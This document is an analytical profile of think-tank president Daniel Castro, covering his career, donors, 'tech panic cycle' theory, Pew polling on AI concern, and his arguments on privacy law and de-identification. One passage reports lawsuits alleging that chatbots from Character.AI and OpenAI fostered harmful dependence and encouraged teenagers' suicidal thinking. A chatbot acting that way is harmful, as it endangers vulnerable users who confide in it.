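# Daniel Castro's work at ITIF and the Center for Data Innovation

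## Who is Daniel Castro, and what positions has he held?

Daniel Castro is a Washington technology-policy analyst and, since 4 May 2026, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes technological innovation. He also founded ITIF's centre for data and AI policy, the Center for Data Innovation ("the Center"). He has worked at ITIF since 2007, writing on privacy, open data, internet policy and artificial intelligence, and has long argued that public fear of a new technology tends to rise, peak and fade in a recurring cycle. Apart from an early job as a government auditor, he has worked on policy from outside government. The only US government appointment listed in his official biography is an unpaid seat on an advisory council at the Department of Commerce.

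### ITIF and the Center

A think tank studies public policy and publishes its conclusions, usually in the hope of changing what governments do, but it has no power to make rules. ITIF is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit under US tax law. Its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but it may not campaign for candidates and may lobby only within limits.

ITIF calls itself nonpartisan, and former congressmen Philip English, a Republican, and Ron Kind, a Democrat, co-chair its board. But it is not neutral about technology. The World Economic Forum's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation*, a profile in ITIF's own terms, gives its mission as promoting policies that "accelerate innovation and boost productivity", and does not mention slowing any technology down as part of that mission. ITIF adds that policymakers most need its help when an innovation "disrupts incumbents or sparks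 fears".

The Center for Data Innovation is part of ITIF, according to its *About the Center*, and has staff in Washington and Brussels. It works on data policy, AI and the "internet of things" (everyday devices connected to a network). When the Center and ITIF agree, that is one organisation's opinion and shouldn't be counted twice.

Both organizations try to reach policymakers through reports, opinion articles, testimony to Congress, conferences and written comments to regulators. ITIF's biography page, *Daniel Castro*, lists typical examples from 2026. In July, Castro spoke in Beijing on AI companies and international security. In September, ITIF and the XR Association held their sixth annual Washington conference on virtual and augmented reality. Four days later, Castro submitted comments to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, on prices that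 companies tailor to individual customers.

Much of what Castro asks of Congress, including his proposals on privacy and AI, depends on *federal preemption*, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. California, for example, has its own privacy statute. A federal privacy law without preemption would apply alongside it, while a preemptive one would replace some or all of it with a single national rule, which could be stricter or weaker. In November 2025 the Center for Data Innovation promoted his answers to 15 common questions about preempting state AI laws, arguing that the United States can't lead in AI "if every state writes its own rules".

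### From security auditor to think-tank president

Castro earned a bachelor's degree in foreign service from Georgetown University, then a master's in information security technology and management from Carnegie Mellon. He was a visiting scientist at the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh, where he built virtual simulations in which clients could practise with security tools. He then worked at the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, and checked IT security and management controls at federal agencies.

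Castro joined ITIF in 2007, a year after Robert D. Atkinson founded it, and later became vice president. He was director of the Center for Data Innovation by 4 March 2015, when Joshua New (2015) referred to him by that title in *Daniel Castro Appointed to U.S. Commerce Department’s Data Advisory Council*. He also directed the Military Heroes Initiative and the Accessible Voting Technology Initiative, two research projects funded by the US Election Assistance Commission. According to ITIF, the work produced prototypes, pilot projects and the first 3D-printed election hardware.

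On 16 September 2025, ITIF announced that its board had unanimously chosen Castro to succeed Atkinson, who was to retire at the end of April 2026. Castro took over on 4 May 2026. Biographies that give his title as vice president predate the change.

Castro is probably still director of the Center as well as president, though the sources seem to conflict. ITIF's press release of 4 May describes him as "having previously served as vice president and director" of the Center, which suggests that he gave up both posts. His ITIF biography, which lists publications up to mid-November 2026, says he "founded and is director of" the Center, and the Center for Data Innovation's *Daniel Castro* uses the same wording. Both pages call him president, so someone revised them after May. The older phrase may have been left in by mistake, but two current pages are stronger evidence than one ambiguous clause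 in a press release.

### The Commerce Data Advisory Council

A federal advisory committee is a group of outsiders that a US agency sets up to get advice. It can make recommendations but not rules. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs these committees, is meant to ensure that the public knows about their meetings and can take part in them. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* counted 1,009 active committees with 72,200 members in fiscal year 2015, although most of the members and meetings dealt with grant applications.

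The Department of Commerce holds a large amount of public data because it contains the Census Bureau, the patent office and the national weather and ocean agency. In November 2014 it created the Commerce Data Advisory Council to advise the Secretary of Commerce on making that data easier to find, use and combine. The Federal Register notice *Establishment of Commerce Data Advisory Council; Solicitation of Nominations for Membership* (2014) set the council's term at two years unless the Secretary renewed it. Members got travel expenses but no pay, and were subject to the conflict-of-interest rules for special government employees. Nominees had to disclose financial interests that the council's advice might affect, and certify that they were not subject to the federal lobbying-disclosure law.

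The notice allowed for up to 15 members. Secretary Penny Pritzker appointed 19, Castro among them, on 4 March 2015, for terms of two years, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Penny Pritzker Announces Top Data Leaders* (2015). The trade news site FedScoop published the full list in FedScoop's *Commerce Department launches new data advisory council*:

| Employer | Member | Post |
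|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | CJ Moses | General manager |
| Arjuna Solutions | Karin Remington | Chief technology officer |
| Center for Data Innovation | Daniel Castro | Director |
| City of San Francisco | Joy Bonaguro | Chief data officer |
| Code for America | Jennifer Pahlka | Executive director |
| eBay | Vadim Kutsyy | Head scientist for big data |
| Esri (mapping software) | Jack Dangermond | Chief executive |
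| General Electric | Colin Parris | Vice president of software research |
| Global Weather Corp. | Bill Gail | Chief technology officer |
| Google | Christopher DiBona | Director of open source |
| IBM | Steve Adler | Chief information strategist |
| Indiana University | Katy Börner | Professor of information science |
| Intel | Kim Stevenson | Chief information officer |
| LinkedIn | Allen Blue | Co-founder and vice president |
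| Microsoft | danah boyd | Principal researcher |
| Palantir | Brian Schimpf | Global director of engineering |
| Scholarly Publishing and Academic Resources Coalition | Heather Joseph | Director |
| Socrata (open-data software) | Kevin Merritt | Chief executive |
| Zillow | Stan Humphries | Chief economist |

Fourteen of the 19 members of the Commerce Data Advisory Council worked for companies, several of which sell data products or the software to handle them. Castro was one of three members from nonprofits. The department had also promised privacy expertise, and the one member it listed as a privacy expert was boyd, who founded the research institute Data & Society. (FedScoop said Schimpf worked in marketing, but the biography in the council's *About the CDAC*, which describes his engineering work at length, is more believable.)

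The council met five times in eighteen months. At the first meeting, in April 2015, members agreed on ten initial recommendations, listed in the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Hosts Inaugural Data Advisory Council (Video)* (2015). Members wanted better access to raw data, rewards for people who answer government surveys, and faster progress on President Obama's order making federal data "open by default". They also wanted the department to judge its data by results such as job creation.

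Intel hosted the council's second meeting at its Santa Clara headquarters on 30 July 2015, according to the Census Bureau's *Commerce Data Advisory Council (CDAC)*. Members reviewed an early Census Bureau product on income inequality and the patent office's plan to release more of its data. In *Council Advises Continued Data Improvements*, the department's chief data officer, Ian Kalin (2015), summed up much of their feedback as "Thumbs up. Continue the good work." The third meeting was in Boulder, Colorado, in October, with environmental data high on the agenda, according to the Department of Commerce's *Doing More with Data* (2015). The fourth was at Google's New York headquarters on 6 May 2016, where the deputy secretary gave the keynote address (Department of Commerce, *U.S. Deputy Secretary of Commerce Bruce Andrews Delivers Keynote Address*, 2016).

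On 28 October 2016 the members handed Pritzker their final advice, the Commerce Data Advisory Council's *Council Recommendations Report* (2016). It runs to four pages and has five parts:

- The department should make its data work permanent and press Congress and the next president to keep it going.
- It should build up the Commerce Data Service, a new in-house team of data scientists and software developers, and continue that team's training academy for government staff.
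- It should measure properly who uses its data, including how other organisations build the data into their own products.
- It should try out joint "labs" with private companies. Some members had already pledged experts, software and computing power if Commerce could find a fair and transparent way to accept them.
- The council itself should continue and grow.

All of this concerns data that the government publishes, not how companies should treat personal data or build AI, the subjects on which Castro's views are most contested. The report also doesn't attribute any idea to a particular member, so readers can't tell what he contributed.

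The two recommendations about permanence fared badly. The Department of Commerce (2016) described the October session as the last "of the Obama administration", and officials evidently expected more sessions. The Federal Register's *Request for Nominations of Member To Serve* (2016), from 17 November, sought candidates for a council of up to 20. The Federal Register's *Notice of Charter Renewal of Commerce Data Advisory Council (CDAC)* (2016) extended the council by two years, less than a month before President Trump took office. That charter would have run out around the end of 2018. The council is missing from the Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees*, a list that still shows the committees the department closed in 2025, so it probably lapsed before then.

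The Commerce Data Service also closed. In *Death of a Service*, its co-founder Tyrone Grandison wrote that he concluded it was "officially dead" when the team's website sent him to the department's home page. He didn't know when it had closed, but the last archived copy of the site he could find was from 31 July 2017. By his account, the training programme outlived the team because other federal agencies had adopted it as a model.

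ITIF's biography credits Castro with "advisory roles at the highest levels of government and public policymaking", but the only government appointment it names is the Commerce council. An employer writing a flattering biography would be unlikely to leave out a second. Castro has also testified before Congress, and he gave a statement to a Senate forum on AI in 2023 and the keynote at a White House summit on disability and technology in 2016, but none of these was a government appointment. His current board seats are also outside government. He advises EMPOWER, a European research programme on data governance; the Future of XR Advisory Council, which deals with virtual and augmented reality; and the Data Policy Advisory Council, which guides industry.

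### The OPEN Government Data Act

Both biographies also credit Castro with "a key role in advancing" the OPEN Government Data Act, which Congress passed in December 2018 as part of a larger statute on evidence in policymaking. The act requires federal agencies to publish their data in open, machine-readable formats unless there is a reason not to. It put into law the "open by default" policy that had rested on Obama's order.

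His seat on the Commerce council shows his interest in the subject, but his influence on the law is harder to establish. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international network in which the Center is a partner, credits the Center with helping policymakers develop open data legislation. But the network's profile, which describes the Center as "a staunch advocate for robust open data policies", reads like text that the Center supplied, so the claim of a "key role" rests on the word of the organisation he runs. An account from a sponsor of the bill or a rival campaigner would be much stronger evidence.

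### Who pays, and does it matter?

ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, without amounts. They include Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Adobe and Cisco; the telecoms companies AT&T, Comcast and Charter; drug makers such as Eli Lilly and Gilead; and trade associations for the car and wireless industries. One donor is listed as "Anonymous". The Hewlett Foundation's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* records a $100,000 grant to ITIF in November 2020 for general operating support over two years. The Center, like ITIF, describes its supporters in general terms as corporations, foundations and individuals.

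Companies that would bear the cost of privacy and AI rules help pay Castro's salary, and he argues against many such rules. This invites the suspicion that he has a reason, conscious or not, to find their case persuasive. ITIF responds that it publishes its donors' names and follows an internal code of ethics that requires "independence from external direction or bias". It also cites a transparency seal from Candid and three out of four stars from Charity Navigator, two services that rate charities. Those ratings cover disclosure and management, not whether research is independent.

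The donor list shows only a shared interest. In September 2026 Castro published one article warning communities about what they would lose by blocking data centres and another urging Democrats to treat data centres as they treat clean energy. Amazon and Alphabet build data centres. Donors may have shaped his views, or companies may have given money to someone who already agreed with them. He has been enthusiastic about putting data to use since at least his time on the Commerce council. The donors also don't all want the same things. Cable companies and the internet firms that depend on their networks have fought each other in Washington for years. Publishing the size of each gift would help outsiders judge the donors' influence. A clear case of Castro taking a position that cost a large donor money would also help, and would be better evidence of independence than a code of ethics.

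## What is his "tech panic" argument, and does it hold up?

Castro argues that public fear of a new technology rises when critics raise the alarm and fades once people get used to it, by which time most of the feared harms have not happened. He concludes that lawmakers shouldn't legislate while fear is near its peak. The history he has collected is good evidence that strong alarm about a technology is a poor guide to its danger, but much weaker evidence that any particular alarm is false. He expected the fear of AI to pass, but it had not done so by mid-2026.

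He made an early version of the argument in 2011, after privacy groups released a study disputing that companies collect web users' data anonymously. In a statement from ITIF, where he was then a senior analyst, he replied that "the sky is not falling". He said the study had only found known technical problems that websites could fix, and that people had more tools for protecting their privacy than a decade earlier. He still wanted Congress to take modest steps, such as giving the Federal Trade Commission more money to investigate complaints.

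In September 2015 he and his ITIF colleague Alan McQuinn turned that reply into a general theory in *The Privacy Panic Cycle*. They offered it as the counterpart of the "hype cycle", the research firm Gartner's term for how hopes for a new technology overshoot and then collapse. ITIF says privacy panics do harm by leading governments to delay projects such as smart meters and electronic ID, and by putting people off useful products. For example, seven in ten consumers said privacy concerns would stop them using Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles.

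The idea predates Castro and McQuinn. Thierer (2013) wrote about "fear cycles" in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, drawing on the sociologist Stanley Cohen's 1970s research on moral panics. Cohen thought that some panics pass and are forgotten while others permanently change law and social policy. Castro and McQuinn's curve includes only the first outcome.

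Eight years later, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023) extended the theory from privacy to all kinds of fears, including lost jobs and corrupted morals, and renamed it the "tech panic cycle".

### The four stages and who drives them

The stages had the same names from 2015 to 2023. ITIF's *New Report Illustrates How Overheated Rhetoric Creates a ‘Privacy Panic Cycle’* (2015) also names the turning points between them.

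| Stage | What happens | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting Beginnings | Few people know the technology, so few fear it | Point of Panic: critics raise the alarm |
| Rising Panic | Journalists and politicians repeat and amplify the warnings | Height of Hysteria: fear peaks |
| Deflating Fears | People use the technology and see its benefits; scandals cause only brief "micropanics" | Point of Practicality: the technology has become part of ordinary life |
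| Moving On | Most people no longer believe the warnings, and critics turn to something newer | The next technology starts a new cycle |

Grady and Castro blame four groups for keeping the cycle going. In their account, elites resent a technology that lets ordinary people do what only elites could do before, and established industries fear for their income. Professional critics need a danger they can write books about and use to raise money, and news outlets compete to print the most outlandish claim.

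Some of these motives are surely real, but a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. The same suspicion applies to ITIF because of its donors. Adam Thierer, who shares most of Castro's views, thought the 2015 report cast blame too widely by accusing privacy professionals of having a stake in inflating risks. In Technology Liberation Front's *New ITIF Study on “Privacy Panics”* (2015), he replied that many of them work inside technology companies, fixing the problems that start panics.

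The 2023 report illustrates the cycle with books, records and films. Nineteenth-century newspapers blamed cheap novels for suicides and murders. Musicians' unions warned that recordings would put their members out of work, and newspapers linked jazz to delinquency and tooth decay. In 1916 the British Home Secretary, Herbert Samuel, blamed films for much of a rise in juvenile crime. In 1932, as Home Secretary again, he told Parliament that cinema prevented more crime than it caused.

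Grady and Castro never say how long a stage should last. In their history of books, the Trusting Beginnings stage lasts more than three and a half centuries, from Gutenberg's press to 1817, when Samuel Taylor Coleridge complained about the "multitude of books". If a stage can last that long, the curve will fit almost any history in which people once worried about something and later stopped.

### A case in full: RFID tags

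A radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag sends out an identifying number when a nearby reader signals it. Toll booths, passport desks and warehouses use the tags. Castro and McQuinn made RFID one of their main examples. Jordan Frith, a professor of communication at Clemson University, has since written an independent history of RFID.

The opposition came mostly from a consumer group called CASPIAN. Frith writes in *Radio-Frequency Identification* that its protests led the clothing company Benetton to end a trial of the tags in 2003. CASPIAN also campaigned against a Walmart "smart shelf" in Massachusetts that photographed customers when they picked up a tagged product, and Walmart abandoned it. In 2004 a coalition of 39 privacy groups unsuccessfully opposed RFID passports. At least four states banned the forced implanting of chips in people. Some evangelical Christians feared that the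 tags were the "mark of the beast" from the Book of Revelation.

Public attention then declined. In *The Sky is Not Falling*, presented at the launch of the 2015 report, Castro (2015) tracked it by charting the number of articles on RFID privacy in each two-year period from 2000 to 2015. Google searches are another measure, though they reflect all interest in RFID, not just concern about privacy. RFID Journal's *Searching for Meaning in Google's RFID Statistics* (2015) found that searches peaked in 2005 and had dropped to about a fifth of that level ten years later. Frith puts the peak around 2007.

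Castro was right that the worst warnings failed. RFID passports and toll tags spread anyway, and Frith knows of no major RFID scandal in retail over the ten years before he wrote. CASPIAN's founder, Katherine Albrecht, co-wrote the best-known book against the tags, and RFID Journal's *Spychips Book Fails to Make Its Case* complained that it contained no concrete example of anyone whose privacy RFID had invaded. (The reviewer, writing for the industry's trade press, did mention a woman whose estranged husband subpoenaed her toll records in a custody case.)

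But Frith's history undercuts Castro's explanation for why the fear faded. Castro says people relax because they use a technology and find it harmless. Frith found that the protests died down before shops used RFID widely. Tags on individual products, the main target of the boycotts, are only now becoming common, so shoppers can't have learned to trust them from experience. Frith suggests two other reasons. Phones and web browsers may have come to collect so much data that the tags seemed trivial, or the protests may have scared companies into handling data better. He thinks it's impossible to know. Castro can't settle it by counting articles either, since press coverage would have fallen under any of these explanations.

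ITIF had also taken a side in the dispute over RFID, which Castro later held up as a typical false alarm. In May 2006 its president, Robert Atkinson, debated Albrecht at a privacy conference and argued that she vastly overstated the risks, according to ITIF's *RFID* (2006).

### Has the press turned against technology?

In ITIF's *Why So Sad?* (2017), Doug Allen and Castro tried to measure the media's part in tech panics by coding the tone of 250 technology articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* between 1986 and 2013. ITIF's *Is Tech Reporting Too Pessimistic About Tech?* (2017) gives the main result, a fall in clearly positive articles from 15 in 1986 (60% of that year's sample) to 4 in 2013 (16%). The critical share of comments quoted from civil-society groups also rose, from about 46% in the 1980s and 1990s to 77% in later years.

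Allen and Castro argued that technology hadn't become more dangerous over those years. They attributed the change to a growing number of campaign groups and attention-seeking scholars, and to newspapers' need for clicks (ITIF, 2017).

The percentages imply only 25 articles for each of those two years, or about eight per newspaper if the authors split them evenly. More importantly, the study measured tone, not accuracy. A fall in glowing articles could mean that reporters had become alarmist, or that they had stopped copying press releases. The need for clicks also doesn't easily explain a shift that began in the mid-1990s, when the three papers still made most of their money from print.

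Journalists objected. At ITIF's launch event, Ashley Gold of POLITICO said that "Technology works" isn't a news story, while a crash that hurts someone is. Bennett (2017), in *Journalists too mean to tech companies*, argued that journalists work for readers, not the industry. ITIF's *A More Critical Tech Press Crucial to Technological Progress* (2017) replied that reporters should check claims more carefully, including ITIF's as well as its critics'. That is good advice, whatever the study proved. ITIF also acknowledged that the study left out online media, which by then produced much of the coverage.

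### The advice to wait

In May 2023 Grady and Castro placed generative AI, which produces text, images and music on request, in the Rising Panic stage, close to the Height of Hysteria. They urged policymakers to "hit pause" on any new law aimed directly at generative AI until the cycle reached its last stage. They argued that any necessary new laws should deal with "actual harms, not imaginary ones", a preference Castro also expresses in his case against precautionary regulation.

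A legislature that followed this advice would take up the subject only after voters had stopped asking it to, because the last stage begins when most people no longer believe the warnings. The advice is also hard to reconcile with the report's own list of real risks, which includes deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). A law against deepfakes would target an actual harm, but it would also directly target generative AI, so the advice seems both to permit such a law and to delay it. Grady and Castro could reply that a law against impersonation needn't mention AI. That would work for some harms, but it supports drafting laws well and doesn't justify waiting for the public to calm down.

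They also argued that earlier governments had been unlikely to do much to restrict new creative technologies, but their own chapter on film describes the opposite. British censors banned *The Public Enemy*, Danish police had orders to stop offensive pictures, and Hollywood's production code required films to uphold "Christian values". Film survived this. Regulation may do less damage than Castro fears, or the censors may have done harm that nobody now counts, but the case doesn't show what happens when governments leave a technology alone.

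### Where he caught critics out

The report is at its best when Grady and Castro check specific claims. The campaign group Access Now said that Microsoft had trained Vall-E, a voice generator, by secretly listening to calls on its Teams service. Grady and Castro pointed out that Microsoft had used a public collection of recordings. Vice ran a headline saying that AI would affect 80% of American workers' jobs, but the researchers had said that about 80% of workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected. Tristan Harris, a former technologist who campaigns against social media, said that nobody had panicked about bicycles, although newspapers had accused them of driving people insane.

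Other corrections are less well supported. The linguist Noam Chomsky had predicted that chatbots would misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to others, when it means that others can't talk to him. Grady and Castro said ChatGPT recognised both meanings. But the answer they printed explains the shorter phrase "John is too stubborn" and adds that stubborn people can be hard to communicate with, which hardly tests Chomsky's grammatical point. They were right to reject Senator Christopher Murphy's statement that ChatGPT "decided to teach itself" chemistry, but they gave no source for their own claim that it was only parroting what others had written on the subject.

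### Telling a panic from a warning

Castro's main examples are all technologies that people now accept, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often alarms are false. Early warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol, for example, were right. Castro could fairly answer that he is writing about information technology, where harms are often easier to reverse than lung disease. He would still need to count the justified alarms in that field as well as the false ones.

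Google Glass shows how the theory can accommodate a case that seems not to fit it. In Inman's *Why irrational fears of technology slow down innovation* (2015), Castro said privacy fears killed the device. The survey of consumers who said they wouldn't wear it gives his claim some support, but products also fail because they cost too much or do too little. Because Google discontinued the device, nobody found out whether people would have come to accept it.

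I don't see how a politician could use the cycle to recognise a panic while it is happening. Before anyone knows the outcome, a justified alarm looks much like a false one, because in both cases specialists warn, journalists amplify the warnings and politicians respond. The same problem troubled Thierer, who complained that the 2015 report avoided the question of which privacy harms are serious enough to deserve alarm, and admitted that his own work often did too.

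At the launch event, Castro said governments should step in once there is clear harm and leave hypothetical harms alone. ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* also records his view that privacy advocates play an important role in identifying harm to consumers. Waiting for harm is workable when the damage is small and a court or regulator can fix it afterwards, but it works badly when the damage is large or permanent. Politicians can't tell from the shape of the fear curve which kind of case they are facing.

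### Did the warnings help?

Tim Henwood of New Zealand's privacy office raised a different objection two months after the 2015 report. In *Panic in Privacy City* (2015), he argued that warnings help prevent the worst outcomes by influencing laws and social norms and by alerting designers to dangers they should avoid. On this view, a fear that never came true may still have been useful. He gave the example of researchers who hacked a Jeep to demonstrate a weakness after years of unheeded warnings.

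The 2023 report contains evidence for Henwood's view. In 1942 the American musicians' union banned its members from making recordings, and it relented in return for royalties. Grady and Castro say the panic ended with that deal. So musicians stopped fighting records after winning a share of the money, not after finding that their fears were baseless. Grady and Castro also concede that past fears could reflect real risks, because "society and markets often adapted to mitigate risks".

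That concession weakens the argument considerably. If people adapted partly because critics warned them, then telling policymakers to discount the critics could remove one of the reasons things turned out well. It is hard to say how much the warnings contributed. Frith treats their influence in the case of RFID as one possibility among several, and Henwood offers no measurements either.

### Chatbots and suicide

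Grady and Castro treated a *Brussels Times* report that a man killed himself after talking to a chatbot as a typical symptom of panic. They called it dangerous to imply that the chatbot was a cause, and compared the story to nineteenth-century articles blaming suicides on novels. They were right that one event following another doesn't prove a causal link. But the fact that newspapers were wrong about novels in 1897 is no evidence about a chatbot in 2023, which, unlike a novel, can reply to a user who describes wanting to die.

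Lawsuits have since brought the question to court. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that its product had drawn him into a harmful dependence and contributed to his death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, finding them legally adequate if true without deciding whether they were true. That August the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, which does not establish whether the product caused the alleged harm.

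These cases make the comparison with novels look hasty, because the families' allegations concern particular conversations and design choices that a court can examine. The cases don't prove that the Belgian report was correct, though.

### Has fear of AI faded?

ITIF's *Pew Survey Offers Further Evidence of the Privacy Panic Cycle* (2016) predicted that concern about newer technologies, such as smart thermostats, would decline if the Pew Research Center repeated its survey a few years later. To support this, it compared Pew's results with older polls. In 2005, only 15% of respondents agreed with employers using cameras to catch thieves, compared with 54% in Pew's survey. ITIF admitted that the surveys used different methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

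For AI there is a better test, because Pew has asked Americans the same question since 2021: whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. Pew Research Center reports these percentages:

| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
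| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, as Grady and Castro's account of a rising panic would suggest, and has since moved only within the range of sampling error. Pew has let some people answer by phone since 2024, but that can't explain the jump, which happened when everyone still answered online.

Familiarity hasn't brought the expected calm either. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that chatbot use had risen substantially since summer 2024, although Pew had changed the question's wording. About a quarter of adults now used chatbots daily, but more people still expected AI to harm society than to benefit it. Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reported that concern was rising among young adults.

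Other pollsters get similar answers. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five surveys with different wording and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported a poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

Castro has long warned against making policy from polls, and a worried public can be wrong. His theory also sets no time limit for fear to subside, so three years of steady concern can't refute it. But his advice to pause until fear subsided had no time limit either, and three years after he gave it, Pew's figures didn't indicate when the pause would end.

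## What does he argue about privacy and data law?

Castro wants Congress to pass a single privacy law that covers every technology, replaces the state laws and leaves enforcement to government. He also thinks companies and researchers can safely share most personal data once they remove whatever identifies people. The case for one national law is reasonable, but his best-known estimate of the state laws' cost is weak. His critics have had the stronger arguments about anonymized data since 2014.

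### AI and older privacy problems

In a written statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum on 8 November 2023, Castro (2023) said AI may worsen some privacy problems but creates no fundamentally new ones. Hackers may steal what people tell a chatbot, and a model may repeat personal details from its training data. AI also makes it easier to watch people, infer things they never disclosed and fake pictures of them.

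Castro argued that the privacy problems associated with AI existed before it. The United States had nearly 1,800 data breaches in 2022. Search engines turned up Social Security numbers long before chatbots existed, and advertisers already guess people's ages and politics. A famous portrait of Abraham Lincoln puts his head on John C. Calhoun's body. Castro concluded that Congress should write general privacy rules rather than rules for AI, and he cited the panic cycle as a reason not to rush.

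The precedents are real, but they don't show how much AI adds. Castro wrote that the problem is that some personal information is public, not that tools can find it. But most people were protected because nobody had time to look. And one of his own examples, software that detects rare genetic conditions from a photograph of a child's face, produces information that wasn't public.

Besides a general privacy law, he asked for:

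- one national rule on notifying people of data breaches, in place of more than 50 state and territorial ones
- laws against sharing intimate images without consent that also cover fakes
- accuracy standards for facial recognition bought with federal money, including error rates by age, race and gender, and guidance for police
- more research on privacy-enhancing technology, such as encryption that lets a computer process data without reading it

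In May 2025, the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether real or AI-made. ITIF still prefers general rules. In October 2026, it opposed special restrictions on smart glasses and recommended relying on existing laws and a federal privacy act instead, according to ITIF's *Privacy*.

### Does removing names protect people?

Castro's statement also described "data privacy vaults", which replace personal details with de-identified data before a chatbot sees them. De-identification removes or alters data so that nobody can readily tie a record to a person. Lawyers and policymakers have argued over how well it works since at least 2009, when the law professor Paul Ohm published *Broken Promises of Privacy*, an article on the failures of anonymisation. In June 2014 Castro and Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, defended de-identification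 in a paper, arguing that it could protect the vast majority of information while keeping it useful. ITIF's *Setting the Record Straight* (2014) said commentators had misconstrued the research on re-identification.

A small invented example shows what that research is about. Suppose a hospital deletes its patients' names and releases this:

| Sex | Date of birth | ZIP code | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
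| F | 3 May 1961 | 02139 | Asthma |
| M | 12 June 1974 | 02139 | Depression |
| M | 30 June 1974 | 02139 | Broken wrist |

The voter roll lists John Doe, male, born on 12 June 1974, in the same ZIP code. Only the second row matches him, so anyone with both lists can learn that he has depression. Latanya Sweeney used this method to find the medical record of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts.

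Cavoukian and Castro replied that better de-identification would stop such attacks. According to figures they cited, giving only the month and year of birth cuts the share of people who are unique from 63% to 4.2%. Two rows in the table would then fit Doe, and they called such a match no better than a coin flip. But a colleague who knows that Doe never wore a cast can still pick the right row. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Felten (2014) made the same point in *No silver bullet* about medical records that list symptoms other people can see.

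Their main objection was that most useful datasets now hold hundreds of facts about each person. They cited a study of phone location data in which four random points were enough to single out 95% of people, and two were enough for more than half. Making the locations less precise barely helped. Cavoukian and Castro had also played down an attack on Netflix ratings because the researchers named only two of 480,189 users. Narayanan, who had co-written that study, replied that naming them was a demonstration. Someone who knew a little about a user's taste in films had a better than 80% chance of finding that user's record.

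The two sides also disagreed about the data from a health-prediction contest. Cavoukian and Castro cited an estimate that an attacker had a 0.84% chance of re-identifying a patient. That figure assumed the attacker wouldn't know the order of the patient's illnesses. Narayanan, whom the organisers had asked to test the data, assumed that the attacker knew the year of each visit, and put the chance at up to 12.5%.

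Castro replied within two days with ITIF's *Meet the New "De-Identification Deniers"* (2014), in which he cited opinion surveys and the secret ballot as examples of anonymous data that nobody routinely re-identifies. Outsiders had re-identified people in New York's taxi records, but he said this showed only that the city had de-identified the records badly. He was right that Narayanan and Felten went too far in saying there was no evidence that de-identification works. Narayanan thought the patients in the contest's data were fairly safe from large-scale attack, because there was no suitable public database to match them against.

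Castro conceded that location data and other very detailed records are hard to de-identify. A ballot can be anonymous because it contains almost nothing about the voter, but much of the data companies want to analyse is very detailed.

Others tried to calm the debate. El Emam and Arbuckle, in *De-Identification*, said that nobody had called the method a silver bullet. Daniel Barth-Jones, quoted in IAPP's *Barth-Jones*, compared it to door locks and seatbelts, which are worth having though they guarantee nothing. The comparison is fair up to a point, but released data can't be replaced like a bad lock, and New York couldn't recall the records of 173 million taxi trips.

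Later research mostly favours the critics. In 2019 Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye estimated that 15 demographic facts would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset, even an incomplete one. The Census Bureau protected its 2020 results with differential privacy, which adds measured random noise so that the published figures barely depend on any one person. Castro's 2023 statement also recommends research on differential privacy. His vaults are still open to re-identification, because they hide a patient's name from a chatbot but not the identifying details the patient may tell it.

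### The law he wants

Castro, Dascoli and Diebold (2022), in *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, described their ideal federal law. It would generally let people opt out of data collection, but companies wouldn't have to ask first. It also wouldn't require companies to collect only the data they need, use it only for the purpose they announced, or delete it after a set time. If Congress wouldn't go that far, they thought it mattered most that a federal law preempt state laws and not include a "private right of action", which would let individuals sue.

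Those priorities help explain how ITIF has treated recent bills. It said the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 was not the right law but could be with a few changes. That bill would have let people sue for a court order to stop violations. The SECURE Data Act gives people no right to sue and overrides state laws. Representative John Joyce introduced it on 22 April 2026, the first major attempt at a general privacy law in this Congress, according to Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, in *SECURE Data Act*. Castro endorsed it the same day in a statement for ITIF (2026), contrasting its "real safeguards" with the "box-checking" of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. In July, ITIF's *Waiting for a Better Congress on Data Privacy Won't Work* (2026) warned that the bill would fail without support from both parties.

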